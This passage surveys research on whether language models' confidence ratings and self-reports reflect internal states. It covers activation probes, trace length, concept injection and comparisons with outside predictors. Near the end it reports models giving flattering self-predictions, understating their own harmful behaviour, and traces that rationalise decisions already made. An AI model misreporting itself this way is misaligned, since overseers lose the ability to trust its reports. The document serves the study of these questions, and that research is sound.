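A probe meant to detect the model's final answer can also pick up a word the model is about to write instead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate mentioned and for the final answer, and applied both at the same positions. In Qwen3.5 4B, just before a wrong candidate appeared in the reasoning, the next-candidate probe was right 97% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22% of the time, close to chance.

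However, Qwen3 8B showed the opposite pattern on multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode on. The final answer was much easier to read from the activations than the next option, and it was readable before the trace had mentioned any option. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. The early signal therefore indicates what the model will answer, not whether that answer is right.

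Other work has found information about correctness in the activations of reasoning models. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which linear probes predicted whether an answer would be correct, accurately enough to stop some traces early. Boppana and colleagues also stopped traces early, once their probe's confidence in an answer reached 95%. DeepSeek-R1 then kept 97% of its performance on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens.

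However, written hesitation was more common when DeepSeek-R1's activations were less settled. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. These responses contained 0.020 changes of course per step, such as backtracking or reconsidering, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues could not establish whether the hesitation or the unsettled activations came first, because the order varied with the model, the dataset and the size of the window they searched.

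A decision that the network has already made can also shape the text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, decoded whether reasoning models would call an external tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Steering along the decision's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. A confident argument in a trace may therefore result from an earlier decision, and a rating based on that argument would not be an independent check on the decision.

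These experiments show that a reasoning model's activations can contain information that has not yet appeared in its text. None of them involved a confidence rating, so they don't show whether the rating uses that information.

### The length of the trace

A long trace can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Devic and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the Qwen 2.5 models they came from, on ten datasets. In the reasoning models, answers with shorter traces were more likely to be correct. Trace length predicted correctness nearly as well as stated confidence did, on average within two or three points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. This held even when the prompt did not mention confidence.

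They also combined the two signals by putting each on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{c - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c} - \frac{L - \bar{L}}{\sigma_L}$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence, *L* is the length of the trace, and the bars and sigmas are means and standard deviations over the dataset. For the models with 32 billion parameters, the combined score was the best of the three in 110 of 120 comparisons, so the rating contains information that length does not. But a model could improve its ratings considerably just by lowering them after a long trace, and an outside observer could make the same adjustment using only the token count.

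Devic and colleagues found no such signal in the original models and concluded that reasoning training creates it. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found otherwise on competition mathematics, where length predicted correctness about as well in models using a reasoning mode (mean AUROC 0.872) as in models not using one (0.878). On multiple-choice questions, the values ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. Althoubi suggests that the question format explains the disagreement, since responses to open-ended mathematics vary much more in length than responses to multiple-choice questions.

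The number of doubt words may also partly reflect length. In Qwen3 8B, the number of expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after Althoubi controlled for length. However, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that wrong answers in one set of puzzles came with denser hedging even after controlling for length, while a second task showed no clear effect. *SELFDOUBT* reports that stated confidence and length are both unreliable across models, and proposes using the ratio of hedging to explicit self-checking instead.

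How uncertainty changes over a reasoning trace may be more useful for predicting correctness than the trace's total length. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* measured this change, including the slope of the uncertainty and how closely it followed a straight line. These features predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models.

### Whether reasoning improves the ratings

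Devic and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in five of the six reasoning models than in the models they were trained from. Because that comparison covers the whole effect of training, it doesn't show whether the gain came from reading the reasoning trace or from a better internal signal.

Other evidence is less favourable. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues in which a chain of thought raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, and a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning made reasoning models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) suggests this may happen because longer reasoning makes the text more consistent with itself, which in turn raises the model's confidence. A model can be overconfident and still show the better discrimination that Devic and colleagues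 report.

Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. The probability of a match rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. Agreement between samples is a less reliable sign that an answer is right when the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

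Reasoning also changes the meaning of the answer log-probability. Once the trace has concluded that the nest is a form, the answer "form" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the conclusion was. The model's overall preference for an answer *a* to a question *q* depends on all the traces *r* it might have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to "form" and 40% to "burrow", and after each trace the model gives the answer it reached with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "form" is about 0.60. Comparing stated confidence with the answer's log-probability from one run would therefore leave out most of the model's uncertainty, and could make the stated confidence look more independent of the answering process than it is.

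Althoubi found that, in a predictor combining six signals, the log-probability had a positive weight for Qwen3 8B with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on, so in the latter case a more certain final token counted against the answer. The sign did not change in the larger model.

### Separating the text from the activations

Editing the trace is the simplest test, but it can't by itself separate the effect of the wording from that of the activations, because changing the wording also changes the activations. *U-Space* (2026) lengthened traces without adding information, kept the question and answer fixed, and found that its uncertainty estimates shifted with length. Applying the same procedure to stated ratings would show whether a longer trace lowers confidence even when it contains no extra doubt. Adding or removing written doubts while keeping the length constant would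 test the effect of the wording.

Researchers can also change the activations without changing the text, as the swap in Magistral did. A more specific test would use two traces that reach the same answer, one hesitant and one direct. The researcher would copy the newline's vector from the hesitant run into the direct one and block later tokens from attending to the trace and the answer. A lower rating would mean that the newline had stored something about the hesitation. Removing the block would show whether the stored signal still affects the rating when later tokens can also attend to the direct text, which favors a higher rating.

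One could test whether the rating depends on the trace by blocking attention to it from the answer onwards, while leaving the question and answer visible. If the AUROC fell to its level without reasoning, the improvement must come from the trace. If letting only the newline attend to the trace restored the AUROC, the newline would be enough to collect the relevant information. Blocking an equally long stretch of irrelevant text would serve as a control.

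Researchers could use performative traces to test, without intervention, whether a model relies on its written text when it rates its confidence. In these traces, the model weighs several options in writing while the probe predicts its answer with high confidence throughout. Researchers could ask for a rating after such a trace and compare it with ratings given after direct traces where the probe's confidence is just as high. If the hesitant wording lowered the rating, the model would be relying on its text. If the ratings were equally high, but a separate reader given the same traces rated the hesitant ones lower, the model would be using something that the reader could not get from the text.

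## What tracing to activations shows about introspective access

Even if a confidence rating depended on something in the activations that no reader could infer from the text, researchers would still disagree about whether the model had introspected, because they define introspection differently. Some require only that the right internal state cause the report, while others also require that the network represent that state as its own.

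### Definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the most permissive definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require introspection to be immediate or to give privileged access to one's own mind, as philosophers have traditionally held that human introspection does.

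When they asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of the creative process, the account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. They attribute the account to imitation of human writers and do not count it as introspection. They also asked whether the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, was high or low. With a low setting, Gemini's answer described its recent responses as consistent and focused, and correctly concluded from this that the temperature was low. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the report was based on that text.

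The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that such a definition is plausible only if it specifies which causal processes count. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, and they correctly report a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They also repeated the sampling temperature test with four other models, which nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

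In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to show introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. If a model calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded. The state must influence the description internally, rather than through the model's own output, as it did in Gemini's temperature report. Finally, the network must form a metacognitive representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", before or while it reports the state. An impulse to write the word "love" would not be enough. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last condition.

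Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require introspection to involve both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another representation. Taking internal states as input is not enough, since every layer does that. Sentiment analysis also reads internal states, but it is not considered introspection. Research on confidence uses "second-order" less strictly, requiring only a partly independent evaluation of the answer. Evidence that a confidence rating contains more than the answer's probability would therefore not meet Singh and colleagues' standard.

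### From a readable signal to a report about oneself

Experiments on confidence can support claims of very different strength:

| Claim | What tests it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Activations contain information that predicts the rating | Probes | Found in several models |
| Changing those activations changes the rating | Steering, restoration, swaps | Found in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with weaker evidence from Magistral Small |
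| The rating normally depends on the signal | Ablation, attention blocking | Partly established |
| The signal represents the model's own state, not only how well the answer fits the question | Cases where the two differ | Not tested |
| The rating is better than an outsider's estimate | Comparison with outsiders who see the same text | Tracing activations cannot show this |

There is only partial evidence that the rating normally depends on the signal. Blocking all later attention to Gemma's answer changed most ratings, but it removed the content of the answer along with any evaluation of it. Swaps test the effect of a transplanted vector, but they don't measure how much the network normally relies on its own vector.

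Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires little more than a normal causal link between the model's internal state and its report, but the report must also describe that state accurately. Taken literally, "90%" is a claim about the answer, not the model. It is a self-report only if we read it as describing the model's evaluation of the answer, and Kumaran's results suggest that it may instead describe the model's readiness to stand by the answer.

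Whether a rating satisfies Lindsey's internality condition depends on which state it is supposed to describe. The rating may fail the condition if it is supposed to describe how strongly the model preferred "form" when it chose that answer. Interventions at the colon before the answer did not affect Gemma's rating, so this preference may influence the rating mainly through the written word "form". The rating can satisfy the condition if it is supposed to describe the evaluation stored just after the answer, because that evaluation can reach the report position through attention alone when the model gives its rating without reasoning in writing.

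A model could also do better than an outsider without representing its own state. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that has to predict its own response to a prompt. It could compute the response internally and base its prediction on the result. An outsider with only the prompt could not do this, but the process need not include any representation of the model's states. It is also possible to represent a state and still judge it less accurately than an outsider does. For example, people can recognise that they are anxious but judge how anxious they are less accurately than a close friend.

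### Answering by looking at the world

A person can also answer a question about their own mind by thinking about the world. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans considered the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" To answer it, a person thinks about world politics, just as they would if asked whether there will be such a war, and doesn't have to search their mind for a belief. Philosophers call this procedure transparent because the person looks through the question about the mind to a question about the world.

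Alex Byrne developed the idea in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) into the rule that if something is the case, you should believe that you believe it. The rule is unusually safe because anyone who follows it already takes the thing to be true, so they are right that they believe it, even if the thing is false. It works only for one's own beliefs, since a person can't learn what a neighbour believes from facts about world politics. A person can therefore have a special way of knowing their own beliefs without looking inward. Singh and colleagues criticise claims that models inspect their hidden states, and say that indirect kinds of self-knowledge are easier to achieve.

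A model could rate its confidence in the same outward-looking way. For example, it could judge how well "form" fits as the name for a hare's nest and state the result as a number. Many prompts encourage this by asking how likely the answer is to be correct, which is a question about the answer rather than the model. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal after the answer as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The signal also helped predict Gemma's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers, as expected if it concerned the answer rather than the model.

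Answering some questions about a model's own knowledge may not require introspection either. Lindsey mentions an earlier case study of a mechanism that distinguishes familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. It appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. A model could use such a familiarity signal to answer these questions without examining what it has retrieved.

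If introspection requires inspecting one's own states, a stored judgement that "form" correctly answers a question about hares' nests does not count, because the judgement is about hares' nests. On Byrne's less strict account, a model that moved from "this answer is very probably right" to "I am very sure of it" would have learned something about itself, even though it had examined only the question.

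One could reply that this underestimates the role of storage. If the model caches its evaluation, it retrieves that result at the position where it reports its confidence and does not consider the question again. In the swaps between questions, the rating shifted with an internal state while the text stayed the same, which looks more like inspecting that state than thinking about the question's subject.

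The reply shows that the rating comes from inside the network, but not that the network represents it as coming from there. Singh and colleagues compare ordinary programs, which use the values in their memory, with reflective programs, which can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. A network could retrieve the judgement "this answer fits" the way an ordinary program retrieves a number, and the judgement would still be about the answer rather than about the network itself.

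The outward-looking method also works less well for past confidence. When asked "how sure are you?", a model can evaluate its answer again and report the result. That report is bound to be right about how the model evaluates the answer now, but it can differ from how strongly the model favoured the answer when it gave it. Gemma rejected about a third of its own wrong answers when it reread them, so its later judgement was sometimes a poor guide to what had made it choose the answer.

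This difference suggests an experiment. After the model answers "form", the researcher adds a dictionary entry that gives "burrow" as the correct word. The researcher then asks the model, in separate versions of the prompt, how likely its answer is to be right and how sure it was when it answered. A model that judged only the evidence about its answer would probably lower both ratings. A model with access to its earlier state could lower the first and leave the second unchanged. But a model without that access could give the same ratings by inferring from the wording of the question that it had probably been sure, so the researcher would also need to swap the vectors stored after the answer. If the rating of past confidence changed with the swapped vectors and the rating of correctness matched the dictionary, the model would be distinguishing its earlier evaluation from the evidence about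 hares.

### What a model notices when researchers inject a concept

In any one model, the text determines the activations. Whenever a feature of the activations correlates with a report, some feature of the text therefore does too, and the correlation cannot show which of them matters. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the text fixed and setting the internal state *s* themselves. The report is grounded in that state only if

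$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{text},\ s = s_1) \neq P(\text{report} \mid \text{text},\ s = s_2)$$

Lindsey's experiments, first published in October 2025, apply this idea to states unrelated to the conversation. Lindsey obtained a vector for a concept such as bread by recording a Claude model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

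At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never reported one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often.

Detecting an injection is better evidence of introspective access than naming the concept, because a vector for bread can make the word "bread" more likely without any recognition. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem that an intervention can cause an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. They consider detection much less vulnerable to this, since a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of receiving an injection.

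A reader of their post suggested that a model steered towards bread might say "yes" when asked if it detects an injected concept because that answer lets it go on to talk about bread. In response, Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3 235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the concept correctly in at most 13.9% of trials. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the injection stopped before the model began to reply, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept less, especially after injections in later layers. They conclude that the model detects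 that something unusual has happened but not what it was.

Their controls limit even this conclusion. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had received one itself. At a setting where this did not happen, Qwen still claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, although it reported injections more often.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the confidence experiments, detects injections. Soon after the injection, many features each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction. Together they suppress "gate" features in later layers that otherwise promote the answer "no". Resetting the most important gates to their normal level reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection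 from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to report an injection therefore does not show that it lacks the relevant signal.

Gemma's base version, which has not been trained as an assistant, answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection. The ability to tell whether there was an injection came from later training.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything irregular. In some trials they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injection or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections. When the models could also choose manipulation through the text, they still did not reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would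 not prove self-monitoring, because a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length, without representing the vector as a state of the system.

The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* offers a more sceptical explanation. Across 14 open-weight models, it found that injections tend to weaken whatever preference a model has between "yes" and "no". Suppose an injection raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 5. If the difference starts at −10 on a factual question, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model still says "no". If it starts at −4, as it might on the injection question, the same change raises the probability from 2% to 73%. Control questions with very certain answers can therefore hide a general effect.

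On average across the 14 models, injections changed answers to the detection question no more than they changed answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. But individual models showed large effects in both directions, and the analysis included many layers and strengths at which detection may not work. Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on simple factual questions, the opposite of what we would expect from a general weakening. In the post's other main result, models were no more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account well.

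Two further experiments are closer to the idea of stored confidence, because the model has to report on an earlier state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it in the second turn, so the information had to come from the stored keys and values. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how such information could persist, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

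A stored state can therefore influence a later report, but the effect depends strongly on the prompt. The same document reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. The injection also shifted the Qwen model's answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

In the other experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. Injecting the vector for "bread" at positions before the reply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say it had intended the word, while injecting it after the reply did not. Lindsey suggests the model compares the reply with what it had earlier been about to say. But the injection also changed how the model represented the preceding sentence, so the model might have worked out afterwards that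 "bread" was a natural response to it.

### Applying the test to confidence

The interventions on confidence test grounding the same way concept injection does, by changing the internal state while keeping the text the same. But the state they change arises in ordinary use, unlike an injected concept.

But causal bypassing is a more serious problem for confidence. Adding a high-confidence vector and getting the rating "Almost certain" is like injecting a vector for bread and getting the word "bread". The vector might make confident wording more likely without changing the model's evaluation of its answer. In Kumaran's experiment with Gemma 4, steering along a confidence direction also changed how often the model withdrew its answer. This is some evidence against that explanation, because the decision to withdraw an answer does not use the words of the rating scale.

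Researchers could test this more directly with an arbitrary code. They would instruct the model to reply "north" if its answer was more likely right than wrong and "south" otherwise, then reverse the code in half the trials. A vector that only promoted confident wording should not consistently favour either reply. If the intervention made the model reply with whichever word stood for high confidence under each code, it would have changed something the model used to determine its reply.

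That would establish grounding, but the underlying state could still be a judgement about the answer. Singh and colleagues describe further evidence that would support self-representation without proving it. The signal would apply to the range of cases its supposed content implies, and later computation would use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge or to control behaviour. Researchers would also be able to separate the signal from the cue that triggers it.

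By these standards, the confidence signal seems more likely to represent something about the answer than about the model. It applies to GPT-4o's answers as well as the model's own, which fits a judgement that the answer suits the question better than a judgement that the model is sure. The model may use the signal when deciding whether to abstain, but this doesn't show that the signal is about the model, because a judgement that the answer is probably wrong would also be a reason to abstain. To separate the signal from cues such as how familiar a question sounds, researchers would need to test obscure questions that the model can answer and familiar-sounding ones that it can't.

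Confidence may also affect the injection results. Macar and colleagues compared the concepts that Gemma usually detected with those it usually missed. The average difference between the two groups' vectors lay along a direction linked to words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. They suggest this direction may represent something like confidence. When they replaced a usually detected concept's component along this direction with that of a usually missed concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. If the direction resembled the one that changes Gemma's ratings, some reports of an injected thought might result from a change in how sure the model is of its default answer, "no". Other directions also contribute to detection, so this could explain only part of the effect.

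## Whether a model knows more about its own correctness than an outsider

A confidence rating can come from a signal inside the network and still be no more accurate than an outsider's prediction. To check whether it is more accurate, researchers give an outsider the same text and compare the two sets of predictions. The outsider may be a second language model that reads the question, with or without the answer, and estimates the chance that the first model got it right. It may also be a probe trained on the second model's activations as it reads that text. In both cases, the outsider lacks the first model's weights, so it can't recompute the first model's activations.

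The model and the outsider also need the same experience of the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard design, from Binder and colleagues, in which two models train on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Both can learn the patterns in that record, so if the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it is probably drawing on its own internal state.

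### Shared difficulty and agreement

In a hypothetical quiz of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a model gets 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones right. It rates its confidence at 90% on every easy question and 30% on every hard one. These ratings are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.81. Anyone who can tell easy questions from hard ones could rank the answers equally well, so these scores don't show that the model knows more about its own correctness than an outsider.

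*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested probes on three models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether an answer would be correct with 82% to 94% accuracy. A prediction based on how difficult the question looked to an annotator came within 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points of that.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because agreement between models can hide self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions:

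| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Model B's activations perfectly predict whether B will be right, and contain nothing about A. A probe on B can still predict A's results with an AUROC of 0.79, because the two models succeed or fail together on 80 questions. If A's activations contain a signal that correctly predicts A's results 80% of the time, a probe on A has an AUROC of 0.80. The two probes score almost the same, although only the probe on A uses information specific to A.

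The probes differ on the 20 questions where only one model is right. The probe on B is wrong on all of them, so its AUROC is 0. If A's signal is as reliable on these questions as on the rest, the probe on A has an AUROC of 0.80.

### Models that predict each other's results

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had language models predict their own results and each other's on MMLU. They fine-tuned each predictor on about 10,000 past results of the target model, then used the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target's response was correct. In another version the predictor saw only the question and estimated whether the target would get it right. For the two largest models, the AUROCs were:

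| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute its lead when the response is visible to greater knowledge, since a model that knows the right answer can mark another model's work. To remove this general advantage, one can average the two models' leads over their rivals. With *A* for AUROC, and the predictor's initial before the target's, this gives

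$$\text{own-model advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{QQ} - A_{LQ}) + (A_{LL} - A_{QL})\right]$$

The result is +0.013 without the response and −0.017 with it. The same calculation for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gives +0.009 and −0.014. The test set had about 3,500 questions, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.01, and none of these figures is clearly different from zero.

The small disadvantage with the response visible, if it is real, may arise because a model judging its own answer relies on the same mistaken knowledge that produced the error, while an outsider may know better. Consistent with this, Gemma accepted its own wrong answers more often than GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers.

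Fine-tuning could have hidden any self-knowledge the predictors had by teaching them so much about the targets. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with five models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for all five targets, with AUROCs of 0.819 to 0.844 for the other four models and 0.794 for itself. Mistral 7B was the worst of the five at predicting its own results, with an AUROC of 0.633.

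Training a predictor on past results helped far more than using the same model to judge itself. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3 8B predictor on eight models' records of correct and incorrect answers. It predicted whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained yes-or-no judgement. It also predicted Qwen3 8B's correctness better (0.867) than a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on its own record (0.835).

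### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, separated the questions on which models agree from those on which they differ, which Xiao and colleagues had not done. They trained probes on each model's activations at the last token of the question to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they later added Qwen3 32B. Pairs of the three smaller models agreed (both right or both wrong) on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

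They trained every probe on the full range of questions and used the disagreements only for testing. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to reverse the other model's signal, because exactly one model is right on each of those questions.

The table gives the AUROC of the probe on the target's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model, each at its best layer. The ranges cover the four target models.

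| Dataset | All questions | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotPotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
| MATH (mathematics) | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (mathematics) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma had a consistent advantage on factual questions. Its activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting whether the other models were correct, so its advantage may reflect better representations in general.

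On factual disagreements, every model's own probe did better than the outsiders. When Ashuach and colleagues averaged over layers instead, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034, except for Qwen3 32B on Mintaka, where it disappeared. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way up the network. They take this as a sign that the advantage comes from each model's own retrieval of facts.

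In mathematics, the own-model probes had no consistent advantage. The large deficits on GSM1K are based on only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of the smaller models. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any capable model can detect this structure. Timing could also explain the result. The probes read the activations before the first step of a long written solution, when the activations may contain little private information about how the solution will turn out.

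The factual advantage is small in absolute terms. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the outsider's distance from a perfect AUROC, so the scores themselves can be roughly calculated. On TriviaQA disagreements, averaged over layers, the own-model probes scored between about 0.49 and 0.57, and the best outsiders between about 0.46 and 0.56. Some own-model probes therefore did no better than chance. On all TriviaQA questions, both kinds of probe scored around 0.75 for Gemma and Qwen 2.5.

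Selecting disagreements also biases the comparison against the outsider. In the example with models A and B, a probe on A that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the 20 disagreements and still score higher than the probe on B. Ashuach and colleagues argue that general difficulty can't explain their result, because it would lower both probes' scores equally, whereas the outsiders' scores fell further. But an outsider's score should fall further whenever its probe has learned to use the outsider's own chances of success. The extra fall shows that at least one model's activations carry information specific to that model, but that model need not be the target.

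All three smaller models had the advantage on all three factual datasets, so most or all of them probably carry some private information about whether they will get a fact right. Much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the things the question mentions. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. This familiarity could also be private, because models may have learned different things about the same person or place.

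### Reports about settings, reasons and habits

Song and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on another self-report, temperature. Their four models had called their temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence. The researchers also tested whether a model could judge its own temperature better than another model's. They used sentences written at low temperatures (0.5 or below) and high ones (1.5 or above). A model judged the temperature either right after writing the sentence or after receiving the sentence and the instructions that had produced it. Models did no better than chance in any version of the test, and the model that had written the sentence did no better than the others.

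A fluent report about an internal setting can therefore be a poor inference from the text. The result is weaker evidence about confidence, because the software applies the temperature to the network's output scores after the last layer. The setting can affect the activations only through the words already picked, so the model had little information about it that an outsider reading the text would lack. An experiment on grammar is more relevant to confidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgements about sentences matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

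Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations outperformed other models trained on the same record of their behaviour. But Singh and colleagues raise the possibility that the models did this by simulating their own responses. Later tests have often failed to find the advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each did as well for the other model as for itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves, and attributes success at least as much to general ability.

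The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

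$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{with}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 87%, for example, NSG is 7/20, or 35%. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
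|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |

The advantage held in every family, even when the other explainers were stronger models. Some of the advantage may come from the model's own written reasoning, which the other explainers did not have. Gemma 3, which does no such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but it was still statistically significant.

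However, the other models were explaining their own answers, not the target's. An outsider that had studied the target's past decisions might have done as well as the target. Another model's explanation also gave between 88% and 95% as much improvement as the target's own, so most of the benefit was not specific to the target.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about how well models know their broader habits. They measured how often 12 models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a policy, then asked the models to predict these rates. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with its behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when the model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when the researchers used the average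 of other models' predictions about themselves. A model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25).

Asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 9 to 15 percentage points lower. A separate model also predicted the target model's behaviour better than the target did when both were given the target's past results (0.28 against 0.19).

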